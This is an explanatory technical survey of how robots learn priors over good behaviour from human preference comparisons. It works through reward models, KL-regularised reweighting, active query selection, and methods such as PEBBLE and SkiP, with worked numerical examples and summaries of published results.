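# Learning priors over good robot behaviour from human preferences

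## What a preference prior for a robot is

A preference prior is a learned preference for good behaviour that a robot has before it starts on a new task. Engineers build it from many comparisons in which a person picks the better of two attempts by a robot. The prior may be a reward model, which is a network that scores behaviour, or a probability distribution over the robot's actions.

Two videos might both show a five-fingered robot hand catching an object and bringing it to the required position. In one, the fingers end up twisted across each other, while in the other they close round the object much as a person's would. Most people can say at once which they prefer. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used pairs like this to train one reward model for human-like hand motion across many tasks.

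The score an engineer writes for the task is little help here. For the catching tasks in Bi-DexHands, a collection of simulated two-handed tasks, it is

$$r = \exp\left[-0.2\,(\alpha d_t + d_r)\right] + c_4 \sum_i a_i^2$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the object and its goal, $d_r$ is the error in its rotation, $\alpha$ balances the two, and the last term penalises large commands to the joints. Both videos finish with the object in the same place at the same angle, so the first term comes out the same. The penalty does depend on the fingers, but only through the size of the commands, and crossing two fingers need not take bigger commands than curling them.

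Success labels for household jobs also leave out how the robot did the job. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of laying a table, where a success label doesn't record whether the robot pointed a knife at somebody on the way.

### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and reward. At each time step the robot has a state $s_t$, such as its joint angles or a camera image. Its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action $a_t$, such as a target angle for every joint, and a reward function returns a number, $r(s_t, a_t)$. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per attempt, often counting later rewards slightly less.

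A trajectory records the states or images and the actions at each step of one attempt. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The task reward is the hand-written score for completing a particular task, like the catching formula above, and is separate from any score learned from preferences.

Embodiment means the robot's physical form. The Shadow Hand, a common research hand, has 24 joints and takes 20 commands at each step. A simple gripper has two jaws that open and close, so a policy that outputs 20 finger commands cannot run on it.

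### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison is only a choice between two attempts, while reinforcement learning runs on numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired choices, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to segments of behaviour. The reward model gives each step a score $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$. Write $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the sums of those scores over segments A and B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

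$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

The loss for one comparison is $-\log P$ of the segment the person chose, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss over the dataset.

Suppose A sums to 2.0 and B to 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the person chose B, it is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The size of the push on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the option the person didn't choose, so it is also larger if the person chose B (0.73) than if they chose A (0.27). When a person calls the two equally good, Christiano and colleagues count half a vote for each.

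People also click the wrong answer by mistake. If two sums differ by 10, one such mistake produces a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, enough to distort what the network learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of either answer then never drops below 0.05, and the loss never exceeds about 3.

The formula is still in use. In 2026, Torne and colleagues fit the same loss to whole trajectories. Some recent work has moved away from it. *Robometer* (2026) feeds both videos to the network together and has it predict the choice directly. In the paper's own comparison, this raised the agreement between predicted and correct rankings from 0.325 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect.

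A more basic worry is that people may not judge a clip by adding up its moments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip, because the scrape lowers reward and the coming crash has not lowered it yet, but most people would pick the second. The paper's alternative model scores a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, and it predicted people's choices better in a simple delivery game. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum but lets the network weight some moments more heavily, since viewers react strongly to striking events.

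### Why the scores have no fixed zero

If the sums were 102.0 and 101.0 instead of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference would still be 1.0, the probability would still be 0.73, and every loss would be unchanged. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore fix the step scores only up to an added constant. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the probability. Sums of 20 and 10 would make people almost certain to choose A, so the model can learn how far apart the scores should be from the share of people who choose B.

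The constant is often harmless. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, it adds the same amount to each total and doesn't change the ranking. But it can change the ranking when attempts end on success. Suppose a reward model gives every step of a natural motion +0.5. A robot that finishes in 40 steps collects 20, and one that takes 100 steps collects 50. If we subtract 1 from every step, the totals become −20 and −50, and the quicker robot wins. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two reward models. Knox and colleagues found that the standard method did catastrophically badly in small grid worlds where episodes end at a goal, unless they added a fix for this problem. Christiano and colleagues shift their scores to an average of zero, which is a convention and adds no information about what people want.

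### The two forms of a preference prior

One way to use the learned score is to add it to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + w \cdot r_{\text{pref}}$$

Suppose both hand videos earn a task reward of 10, and the reward model gives the natural grip 1 and the twisted grip 0. With a weight $w$ of 2, the totals are 12 and 10, so the natural grip scores higher. But if $w$ is above 10, a graceful motion that drops the object can score higher than the twisted grip that holds it. The graceful motion might get 0 for the task and 1 from the reward model, for a total of $w$, while the twisted grip's total is still 10.

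"Prior" can also mean a reward that exists before training, such as an engineer's best guess. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses preferences to train a correction to this prior, and the total reward is again the sum of the two. The results suggest that keeping the two parts separate is worthwhile. On a simulated button-pressing task, a reward network learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success when it was retrained on preferences, but reached 100% when it was left unchanged and a learned correction was added.

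The other form starts from a base distribution $\pi_0$, meaning the probabilities with which the robot would already choose among its possible motions. It multiplies each probability by the exponential of the motion's score divided by a temperature $\beta$:

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a motion and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two motions start out equally likely and have scores of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, their weights are $0.5 \times e^{2} = 3.69$ and $0.5 \times e^{0} = 0.5$. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 1 they would be 73% and 27%, and at 0.1 the probability of the worse motion would be close to zero.

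The result depends on the base as well as the score. If the robot had started with a 1% chance of the better motion, the same calculation at temperature 0.5 would raise it only to 7%. A motion that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In work on language models, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which $\pi_0$ is the prior belief and the exponential of the score is the evidence (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

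They also show that this distribution is the best answer to a particular problem, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base. In the example, keeping the base distribution gives an average score of 0.5 with no penalty. Always choosing the better motion gives 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, or 0.65. The 88/12 split gives 0.88 minus 0.16, or 0.72, the highest of any split. Without the penalty, the optimal distribution would put all its probability on the top-scoring motion, even if the reward model had scored it wrongly.

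The score's missing zero point does no harm here, because adding a constant to every motion's score multiplies every weight by the same factor, which dividing by $Z$ cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for language models and then rearrange the formula so that a policy can learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, reaches a matching result by working from behaviour back to rewards. When such a change in behaviour is a true Bayesian update, it reveals relative rewards but never their absolute level. However, the constant must be added once per motion, because adding a positive constant at every step favours longer motions.

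According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had the exponential form by 2005 to 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. For a robot, $\tau$ is a whole trajectory and $r(\tau)$ is the sum of its step scores. A robot can change the probabilities of its actions but not the physics, so the learning algorithm looks for the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to the target distribution. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) describes this version, in which the temperature sets the weight of the base policy relative to the summed reward.

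Which form suits a robot depends on where knowledge of the task comes from. The sum gets it from the task reward, while the reweighted distribution must get it from the base policy unless the score also covers the task. A low temperature can make the score override what the base policy knows about the task. Ding and colleagues tried both forms on robot hands and kept the sum, because tuning on the preference score with only a KL penalty badly hurt task completion.

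### Four kinds of transfer

A prior is only worth the name if it helps somewhere new, and "new" can mean several things.

The smallest change is a new object or goal, such as when a robot hand that learned to catch a ball must now catch a pen. The motion is much the same, and a score computed only from the finger joints has the same inputs as before.

Moving to a new task is a bigger step, such as unscrewing a bottle cap when all the comparisons came from catching. A grip that is natural for one task may be useless for the other. Strictly, a task is unseen if it contributed no data to the prior being tested. Catching a pen may also count as unseen under that definition, so it is useful to check how far a test task is from the training tasks.

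Moving from simulation to a real robot can change the physics even when the task and the hand's design stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited comparisons place no constraint on the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If a real finger can slip in a way the simulated one could not, the network can only extrapolate a score for that slip.

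A preference prior learned on one robot may not run at all on a robot with a different body. A reward model that takes 24 joint angles as input can't score a two-jaw gripper, which doesn't have those joints. A reward model that takes video can run on both robots, but its scores would still need to be tested against people's opinions of the new one.

### Who or what gave the labels

In the simplest case, people watch pairs of videos and choose the one they prefer. This takes time, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 segments. Much of the research therefore uses substitutes for human choices.

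A scripted label comes from a program that has access to the true task reward and always picks the segment with the higher total reward. Scripted labels are useful for testing an algorithm because the researcher knows the right answer, but they are a poor substitute for human taste. A program that rewards only task completion would score the two hand videos as a tie.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, makes its scripted teachers more like humans by giving them faults. They choose with some randomness, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip some questions and sometimes flip an answer by mistake. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this approach to labels for single segments. But the teachers' answers are still based on the task reward, so the faults make them less reliable without adding a preference about things like twisted fingers.

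The effect of replacing human labels with scripted ones varies by task and method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained with each kind of label on seven simulated datasets and averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On the four arm tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, the scores were within two points of each other. On one walking dataset, the score was 108.1 with scripted labels but 90.8 with human ones. These scores measure task performance, and a person and a program should agree about whether a door is open, so the close match on the arm tasks is little evidence that they would agree about style. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one of the methods it tested did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and warns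 against treating the two as interchangeable.

Researchers can make synthetic comparisons without a known task reward or a person choosing between two attempts. They can pair a successful attempt with a failed one and label the success as better, or have another model judge. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, to label a simulated arm's attempts. A prior trained on such labels reflects the model's judgements of good behaviour, which may or may not match people's.

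One dataset can also mix human and automatic scores. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) gives every trajectory a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed. People scored the robot's attempts, the failures that someone acted out by guiding the arm by hand, and the videos of humans, while a simulator scored its own trajectories automatically from task milestones. All the scores share one scale, so a comparison can pair a trajectory scored by a person with one scored by the simulator.

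## 2011 to 2021: robots learn single tasks from comparisons

Researchers first used comparisons to train robots when nobody could write a reward or give a demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed a method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with robot swarms in mind. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, and so be unable to write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour. In the follow-up paper, *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argued that the engineer can often still say which of two attempts was better.

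### Ranking whole attempts

In each round of the 2011 method, the robot runs a policy, an expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a scoring function to the ranking, and the robot searches for a high-scoring policy to run in the next round.

To score an attempt, Akrour and colleagues grouped similar readings from the robot's eight infrared sensors and two motors into clusters, then measured the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of those shares. The algorithm looks for weights that put each attempt at least one point above every attempt the expert ranked lower, with a penalty for any pair that falls short. If the robot spent more time with nothing in sensor range and both wheels turning forwards in the higher-ranked attempts, the cluster for those readings gets a positive weight.

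The search makes random changes to the best policy so far, runs the variants, and picks the one with the highest sum of its learned score and a bonus for differing from the attempts already on the list. In a maze experiment, the robot tried 70 variants for each one it showed to the expert. It reached the goal after showing the expert 39 variants on average, compared with 140 when the expert judged every variant and the search used no learned score. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score reduced the number of variants the expert had to judge by a factor of about ten.

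The experiments used a rule in place of a human expert and ran entirely in a simulator. In the maze, the rule preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The results therefore show that a learned score can reduce the number of questions asked, but not that the method works with a real person's answers.

The score was also specific to its task. A high weight on a cluster meant that the robot tended to spend more time there in better attempts at this maze, and a cluster it had never visited had a weight of zero. For each new task, the expert started over by ranking two new policies.

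### Correcting a proposed motion

Ranking trajectories helps little if they are all bad, so *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) lets people improve a trajectory as well as choose one. The robots were PR2 and Baxter, each with two seven-joint arms. After the robot proposes a trajectory, the user can tap a better one on a touch screen, push Baxter's arm to a better position by hand, or drag a point of PR2's path on a computer. The user's trajectory only has to be somewhat better than the robot's, so every correction provides a comparison between the two.

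The score is again a weighted sum of features, which the researchers wrote by hand. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of feature values for the robot's trajectory and $\phi(\bar y)$ the list for the user's, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y)$$

If the robot carries a cup of water 5 cm from a laptop and the user moves the path out to 15 cm, the distance feature goes up by 0.10 metres, so its weight goes up by 0.10. The weight is attached to a pair of properties, such as "liquid" and "electronic", so it will also apply to a bowl of soup and a phone. The laptop counts as fragile too, so the same correction raises the weight for keeping liquids away from fragile things, whether or not the user meant that.

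Jain and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the user's ideal trajectory shrinks in proportion to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ after $T$ corrections, where $\alpha$ is the share of the remaining gap that a typical correction closes. Corrections that make only small improvements therefore slow the learning but don't stop it. The full expression adds a term for corrections that make the trajectory worse.

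The experiments covered 35 household tasks on PR2, such as pouring water or carrying a knife near a person, and 16 grocery-checkout tasks on Baxter, such as moving eggs or a flower vase. Experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 grocery trajectories from 1 to 5, but the learning algorithm never saw these ratings. Over the first 20 rounds of feedback, the algorithm's top-ranked trajectory averaged 85% of the best available rating on household tasks and 89% on checkout tasks. A planner with hand-coded preferences got 44% and 57%. Some rules, such as not carrying heavy things over fragile ones, were hard to code by hand.

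Seven people from outside the project also trained the robots. The five who trained Baxter needed about five and a half minutes per task, and a typical task took three re-rankings and two corrections by hand. Two of the five gave low marks to trajectories from a system trained on the expert ratings, which suggests that their taste differed from the expert's and that a score learned from one person may not suit another.

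This work is an exception to the rule that nothing carried over. Weights trained on similar tasks gave the robot a better start when the object, the surroundings or both changed, though changing both was the hardest case. With more feedback, a robot that started from zero caught up completely, so the old weights only saved some early corrections. They could transfer because the researchers had chosen features that were meaningful in more than one scene and had given the robot a complete description of every object's properties.

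### Choosing the question that tells the most

Corrections work when the robot is already doing the task in question. If the robot can choose what to show, it can also ask better questions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, made the algorithm construct its own pairs of trajectories, and tested it on simulated driving. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the mathematics. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of given features:

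$$R(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

For a car, the features might be its speed, its distance from the nearest other car and how well it keeps to its lane. Only the weights are unknown. Doubling every weight doesn't change which of two trajectories is preferred, so the method limits the weight vector's length to at most 1.

With only two features, speed and distance, every possible pair of weights is a point inside a circle of radius 1. The algorithm shows a person trajectory A, with speed 3 and distance 1, and trajectory B, with speed 1 and distance 3. A's reward minus B's is $2w_{\text{speed}} - 2w_{\text{distance}}$. If the person picks B, that difference must be negative, so distance has the larger weight, which rules out half of the circle.

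People make mistakes, so an answer lowers the probability of weights that disagree with it but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the weights (0.8, 0.3), which favour speed, and (0.3, 0.8), which favour distance, are equally likely before the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with the first weights would pick B with probability 0.27, and a person with the second would pick it with probability 0.73. After the person picks B, the first weights have a probability of 27% and the second 73%.

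To choose the next pair, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\left\{\mathbb{E}[1 - p(A \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - p(B \mid w)]\right\}$$

where each term is the amount of probability that the answer in question would remove, averaged over the current beliefs about $w$. Taking the smaller of the two gives the amount removed even if the less helpful answer comes back. If people never made mistakes, repeating the question above would guarantee nothing, because every remaining weight vector predicts B again. Comparing two trajectories that differ only in speed would guarantee the removal of a quarter of what is left. A fast, distant trajectory against a slow, close one would guarantee half.

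The formula can favour useless questions. If A and B are identical, every weight vector gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, so both terms equal 0.5, the highest value the formula can reach, even though the answer would reveal nothing about the weights. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later researchers found the optimisation ill-posed and replaced it with other ways to pick questions.

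Sadigh and colleagues reached the right reward faster with their chosen questions than with questions picked without this kind of planning. But finding a single question took between 79 and 189 seconds on five simulated tasks, according to Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a blog post from Sadigh's laboratory. Bıyık and Sadigh cut this to about four to six seconds by generating ten questions at a time and dropping near-duplicates, though their method needed more questions overall. Most of these tests computed the answers from a random "true" weight vector, but ten people also answered questions for a driving task and a ball-tossing task.

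### What goes wrong when a feature is missing

All of this assumes that the list of features contains everything the person cares about. Suppose somebody dislikes hard braking, but the list has no feature for it. They reject a trajectory that brakes hard in favour of one that happens to stay further from other cars. The algorithm can fit this choice using only the listed features, so it raises the weight on distance. On another road, it may then pick a trajectory that keeps its distance by braking hard.

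More answers may not expose the mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which studied demonstrations and corrections, warns that some wrong setting of the weights may fit the data fairly well, so the mistake looks like slight noise in the person's behaviour. The risk grows with the number of hypotheses, since one of them will usually fit.

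*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) proposed teaching the missing feature directly. A person guides a seven-joint arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The algorithm learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward. This needed less data than inferring the whole reward from demonstrations, but a person still had to notice which feature was missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses a weighted sum of features, which may come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model given the task description.

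Hand-written features also limit how much of what a robot learns can transfer to another task. For example, a weight on the distance to the nearest car doesn't help an arm carrying eggs. Sadigh and colleagues warned that even within driving, the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories seen in training.

### A neural reward model in a loop

Christiano and colleagues replaced the feature list with a neural network reward model that takes the robot's observations and actions directly as input. They trained it alongside the policy. The procedure for a simulated robot is as follows.

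1. The policy controls the robot and produces trajectories. At the start its weights are random, so the robot mostly flails.
2. The algorithm cuts out many pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long. Three reward models, trained on different samples of the comparisons so far, predict which segment in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm sends the person the pairs on which the three disagree most, about one in ten of those it considered.
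3. The person picks the better segment, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
4. The reward models train on all the comparisons collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the average of the three models' scores, and the loop repeats.

In practice the steps run at the same time, and questions become less frequent as training goes on. Because the clips were short, contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. Christiano and colleagues gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in its later experiments, with less than ten times the human effort.

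On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true task reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged "ant", where they did better. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The researchers had also removed the tasks' penalties for large motor torques because people can't see torque in a video, which limits what any number of comparisons can teach about a robot's motion.

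The reward model needed new comparisons as the policy learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the policy, it performed poorly. Its behaviour became unlike anything in the early clips, and there the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. This was discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse a reward model on a new task, because a preference prior is by definition trained before the new behaviour exists.

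### PEBBLE: fewer questions for each task

Christiano and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from fresh experience and then discards it. This protects the policy from out-of-date rewards but wastes most of the robot's experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) switched to soft actor-critic, which stores experience and learns from it repeatedly.

The scores stored with a robot's past experience become outdated as the reward model changes. An early reward model might give a clumsy hop 0.9 because its training data contains little else. After another hundred comparisons it might give the same hop 0.1, but the policy would still be learning from the stored 0.9. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored score each time the reward model changes. This relabelling substantially improved performance on a simulated four-legged walker.

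PEBBLE also changes what happens before the first question. Two clips of random flailing are hard to judge, so the robot first spends 10,000 time steps exploring with no task at all. Its reward in this phase is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. If that neighbour is 2 units away, the reward is 0.69. If it is 0.5 units away, the reward is −0.69. The robot therefore seeks out unfamiliar states, and the person's first clips show more varied and coherent movement. This gives the policy a head start, but it isn't a preference prior, because a novel way to fall over earns as much as a novel way to walk.

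On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Christiano's method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, fell short of that same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six simulated arm tasks from Meta-world, a standard collection of manipulation problems. Those labels were scripted too, so the results show that the method can recover a reward already written in code.

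The human experiments were smaller, and Lee and colleagues acted as the teachers. One of them showed the difference between good behaviour and task success. A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas a walker trained with 200 human comparisons used both legs.

| Simulated behaviour | Comparisons | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
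| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks | Christiano and colleagues |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Authors | Christiano and colleagues |
| Three locomotion tasks | 1,400 each | Script | Lee and colleagues |
| One-legged robot doing a backflip | 50 | Authors | Lee and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot waving a leg | 200 | Authors | Lee and colleagues |

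The number of comparisons used to teach a backflip fell from 900 to 50, but each team judged its own robot, and the figures don't come from a controlled experiment. Fifty comparisons were enough for a single trick with an expert teacher. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors for several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each standard task.

By the end of this period, researchers believed that comparisons could specify a task, even one with no written reward, but that each task needed hundreds or thousands of its own comparisons. PEBBLE starts every run with no comparisons and a new reward model. If a robot had just learned to open a door, nothing it had learned about people's preferences would carry over to opening a drawer.

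## 2021: preference labels filter a library of robot skills

By the time PEBBLE appeared, other researchers had found that short motions copied from recordings of earlier tasks could be reused in a new one. A model of such motions is called a behavioural prior. It makes a robot likely to imitate the recordings, including the bad ones. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) used preference labels to decide which recordings the model should copy most.

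### Skills copied from demonstrations

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, cut recordings into short sequences of actions, which they call skills. Their method, SPiRL, trains three networks on these sequences. An encoder compresses each sequence $a$ into a code $z$ of ten numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into actions $\hat a$. Together they form a variational autoencoder, which minimises

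$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} (a_i - \hat a_i)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the skill's $H$ actions. The second term keeps the encoder's distribution over codes, $q(z \mid a)$, close to a standard normal distribution, so a randomly drawn code decodes into a plausible motion.

The third network, the skill prior $p(z \mid s)$, predicts from the robot's current state which skills came next in the recordings. If the gripper is holding a kettle's handle, lifting should get a higher probability than sweeping the table.

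On a new task the decoder stays fixed. The policy chooses a code, the robot carries out all the decoded actions, and the policy chooses again. With ten-step skills, an attempt of 280 steps needs only 28 choices. The policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde r$ is the task reward collected during one skill and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving away from the skill prior, which serves as the base distribution $\pi_0$ in the reweighting formula.

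Pertsch and colleagues tried this on a simulated kitchen arm, using 400 recordings of people operating it by remote control. The new task was to open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on a burner and switch on the light. The recordings contained each of these actions but not that sequence. The arm completed all four actions in the example runs. Without the skill prior, it got stuck after one, because most skills are useless at any given moment and it had to try them blindly.

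*Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) models single actions instead of sequences. Its network $a = f(z; s)$ turns random noise $z$ and a camera image $s$ into an action, so even an untrained policy tends to reach for objects. The function is invertible, meaning that each possible action has a $z$ that produces it, so in principle the robot can still do things that the recordings never showed.

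In practice this guarantee was weak, because the prior could leave an action possible but make it very unlikely. A prior trained on picking things up and putting them down also helped with tasks that only required grasping, but one trained only on grasping left success close to zero on pick-and-place tasks. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because those tasks require the gripper to open, which never happened in the training data.

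Neither method distinguishes good recordings from bad ones, because both are trained to reproduce whatever the data contain. This is especially true of SPiRL's skill prior, which is trained with a form of KL divergence that heavily penalises leaving out any skill in the data, including clumsy ones. Singh and colleagues dealt with the problem before training by discarding every trajectory that didn't end with a successful grasp or a moved object, which works if somebody can write a rule for which trajectories to keep.

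### From yes-or-no labels to weighted skills

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with preference labels. Their method, SkiP, starts with labels that mark 10% of the recorded trajectories as preferred or not preferred. A classifier $P_\psi(\tau)$ learns to predict these labels, then gives every trajectory in the dataset, labelled or not, a probability of being preferred.

Those probabilities become weights in the training of the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues start from a constrained problem: find a distribution over action sequences that favours preferred trajectories without moving further than a set distance from the data. The solution has the exponential form of the reweighting formula, with $\log P_\psi(\tau)$ as the score and a temperature $T$. To fit a network to it, they multiply each trajectory's contribution to training by

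$$\exp\left(\frac{\log P_\psi(\tau)}{T}\right) = P_\psi(\tau)^{1/T}$$

Take two trajectories to which the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The temperature decides how strongly the first one counts:

| Temperature | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 0.1 | Ratio | Share of total weight on the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
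| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues' autoencoder objective weights each trajectory by $P_\psi(\tau)$, the probability of a "yes", which corresponds to temperature 1. By Bayes' rule, multiplying how common a trajectory is by this probability gives the distribution of trajectories that would get a "yes". At temperature 0.5, the weight is $P_\psi(\tau)^2$, the probability that two independent judges would both say "yes".

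The weighting is soft, so a bad trajectory loses influence but stays in the dataset. This protects against a classifier that mislabels some good trajectories as bad. However, if bad trajectories outnumber good ones by nine to one, weighting each good one nine times as heavily only gives the two groups equal total weight.

In the second phase, the robot learns a particular task, and its policy chooses among the weighted skills. There is no task reward, so SkiP also trains a reward model $\hat R(s, z)$ that scores the choice of skill $z$ in state $s$. This model learns from comparisons the same way PEBBLE's does, but each comparison covers far more movement. Each segment contains five skills of ten steps each, so a judge compares two stretches of 50 actions each.

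### Six tasks in a simulated kitchen

Wang and colleagues used the same simulated kitchen as Pertsch and colleagues. To make an imperfect dataset, they mixed 601 expert trajectories with 601 from a policy that moved the arm at random. They trained the classifier on 120 labels. The six test tasks required one, two or three actions in a row, such as moving the kettle, turning on a burner and opening a cabinet. Most tasks took 300 to 1,000 comparisons to learn. Giving SkiP three times as many labels made little difference.

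The main comparison was with an "oracle", which was SPiRL trained only on expert demonstrations and given the true task reward. SkiP matched its final performance on five of the six tasks. SkiP also beat two other methods that had the clean expert data. One was a version of PEBBLE that first copied the experts, then learned from comparisons of single actions. The other had the true reward and a prior over single actions. Since SkiP started from worse data, its advantage over these two methods probably came from working with whole skills.

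Wang and colleagues ran two ablations to test the labels, each with three random seeds. In the first, they removed the weights, so the autoencoder copied expert and random motion equally. With the same kind of reward model in the second phase, the robot solved none of the six tasks.

The second ablation kept the weighted skills but replaced the comparisons with yes-or-no reports of whether a subtask was finished. With the same number of questions, comparisons did better on five of the six tasks. This is probably because a robot that hasn't yet moved the kettle gets "no" every time, whereas a comparison can reward it for getting closer.

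### An easy test for the labels

A program, not a person, answered all of these questions. In the first phase, it labelled each trajectory as structured or noisy. In the second, it chose the segment that made more progress towards completing the task. It could measure progress exactly, including small differences that a person watching a video might miss.

The first-phase labels also required a much simpler judgement than choosing between two competent motions. A random policy makes an arm twitch, and a simple measure of smoothness might have separated the two halves of the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first phase needed so few labels because telling structured motion from noise is easier than judging progress on a task. The experiment therefore shows that SkiP can filter random motion out of a dataset, but it gives little reason to think that 120 labels would be enough to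 teach an arm to carry a kettle with the spout facing away from people.

An unweighted prior trained on junk data doesn't always collapse as completely as it did in SkiP's ablation. Pertsch and colleagues had run a similar test on a robot stacking blocks. It stacked 3.5 blocks on average with clean data, 2.0 when half the data was random, and 1.0 when 75% was random.

A later test in the kitchen suggests that the type of fault matters as much as the amount. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained SPiRL on several damaged versions of the same data and counted how many of four subtasks the arm completed:

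| Training data for SPiRL | Subtasks completed, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Expert | 3.11 |
| A tenth as much expert data | 2.37 |
| Competent but incomplete attempts | 2.62 |
| Expert, with 25% of actions replaced at random | 0.80 |
| Expert, with 50% of actions replaced at random | 0.14 |

The second and fourth rows support the idea behind SkiP. The arm did far better with a tenth of the clean data than with a full dataset in which a quarter of the actions were random, so removing bad data can help even when it leaves much less to train on.

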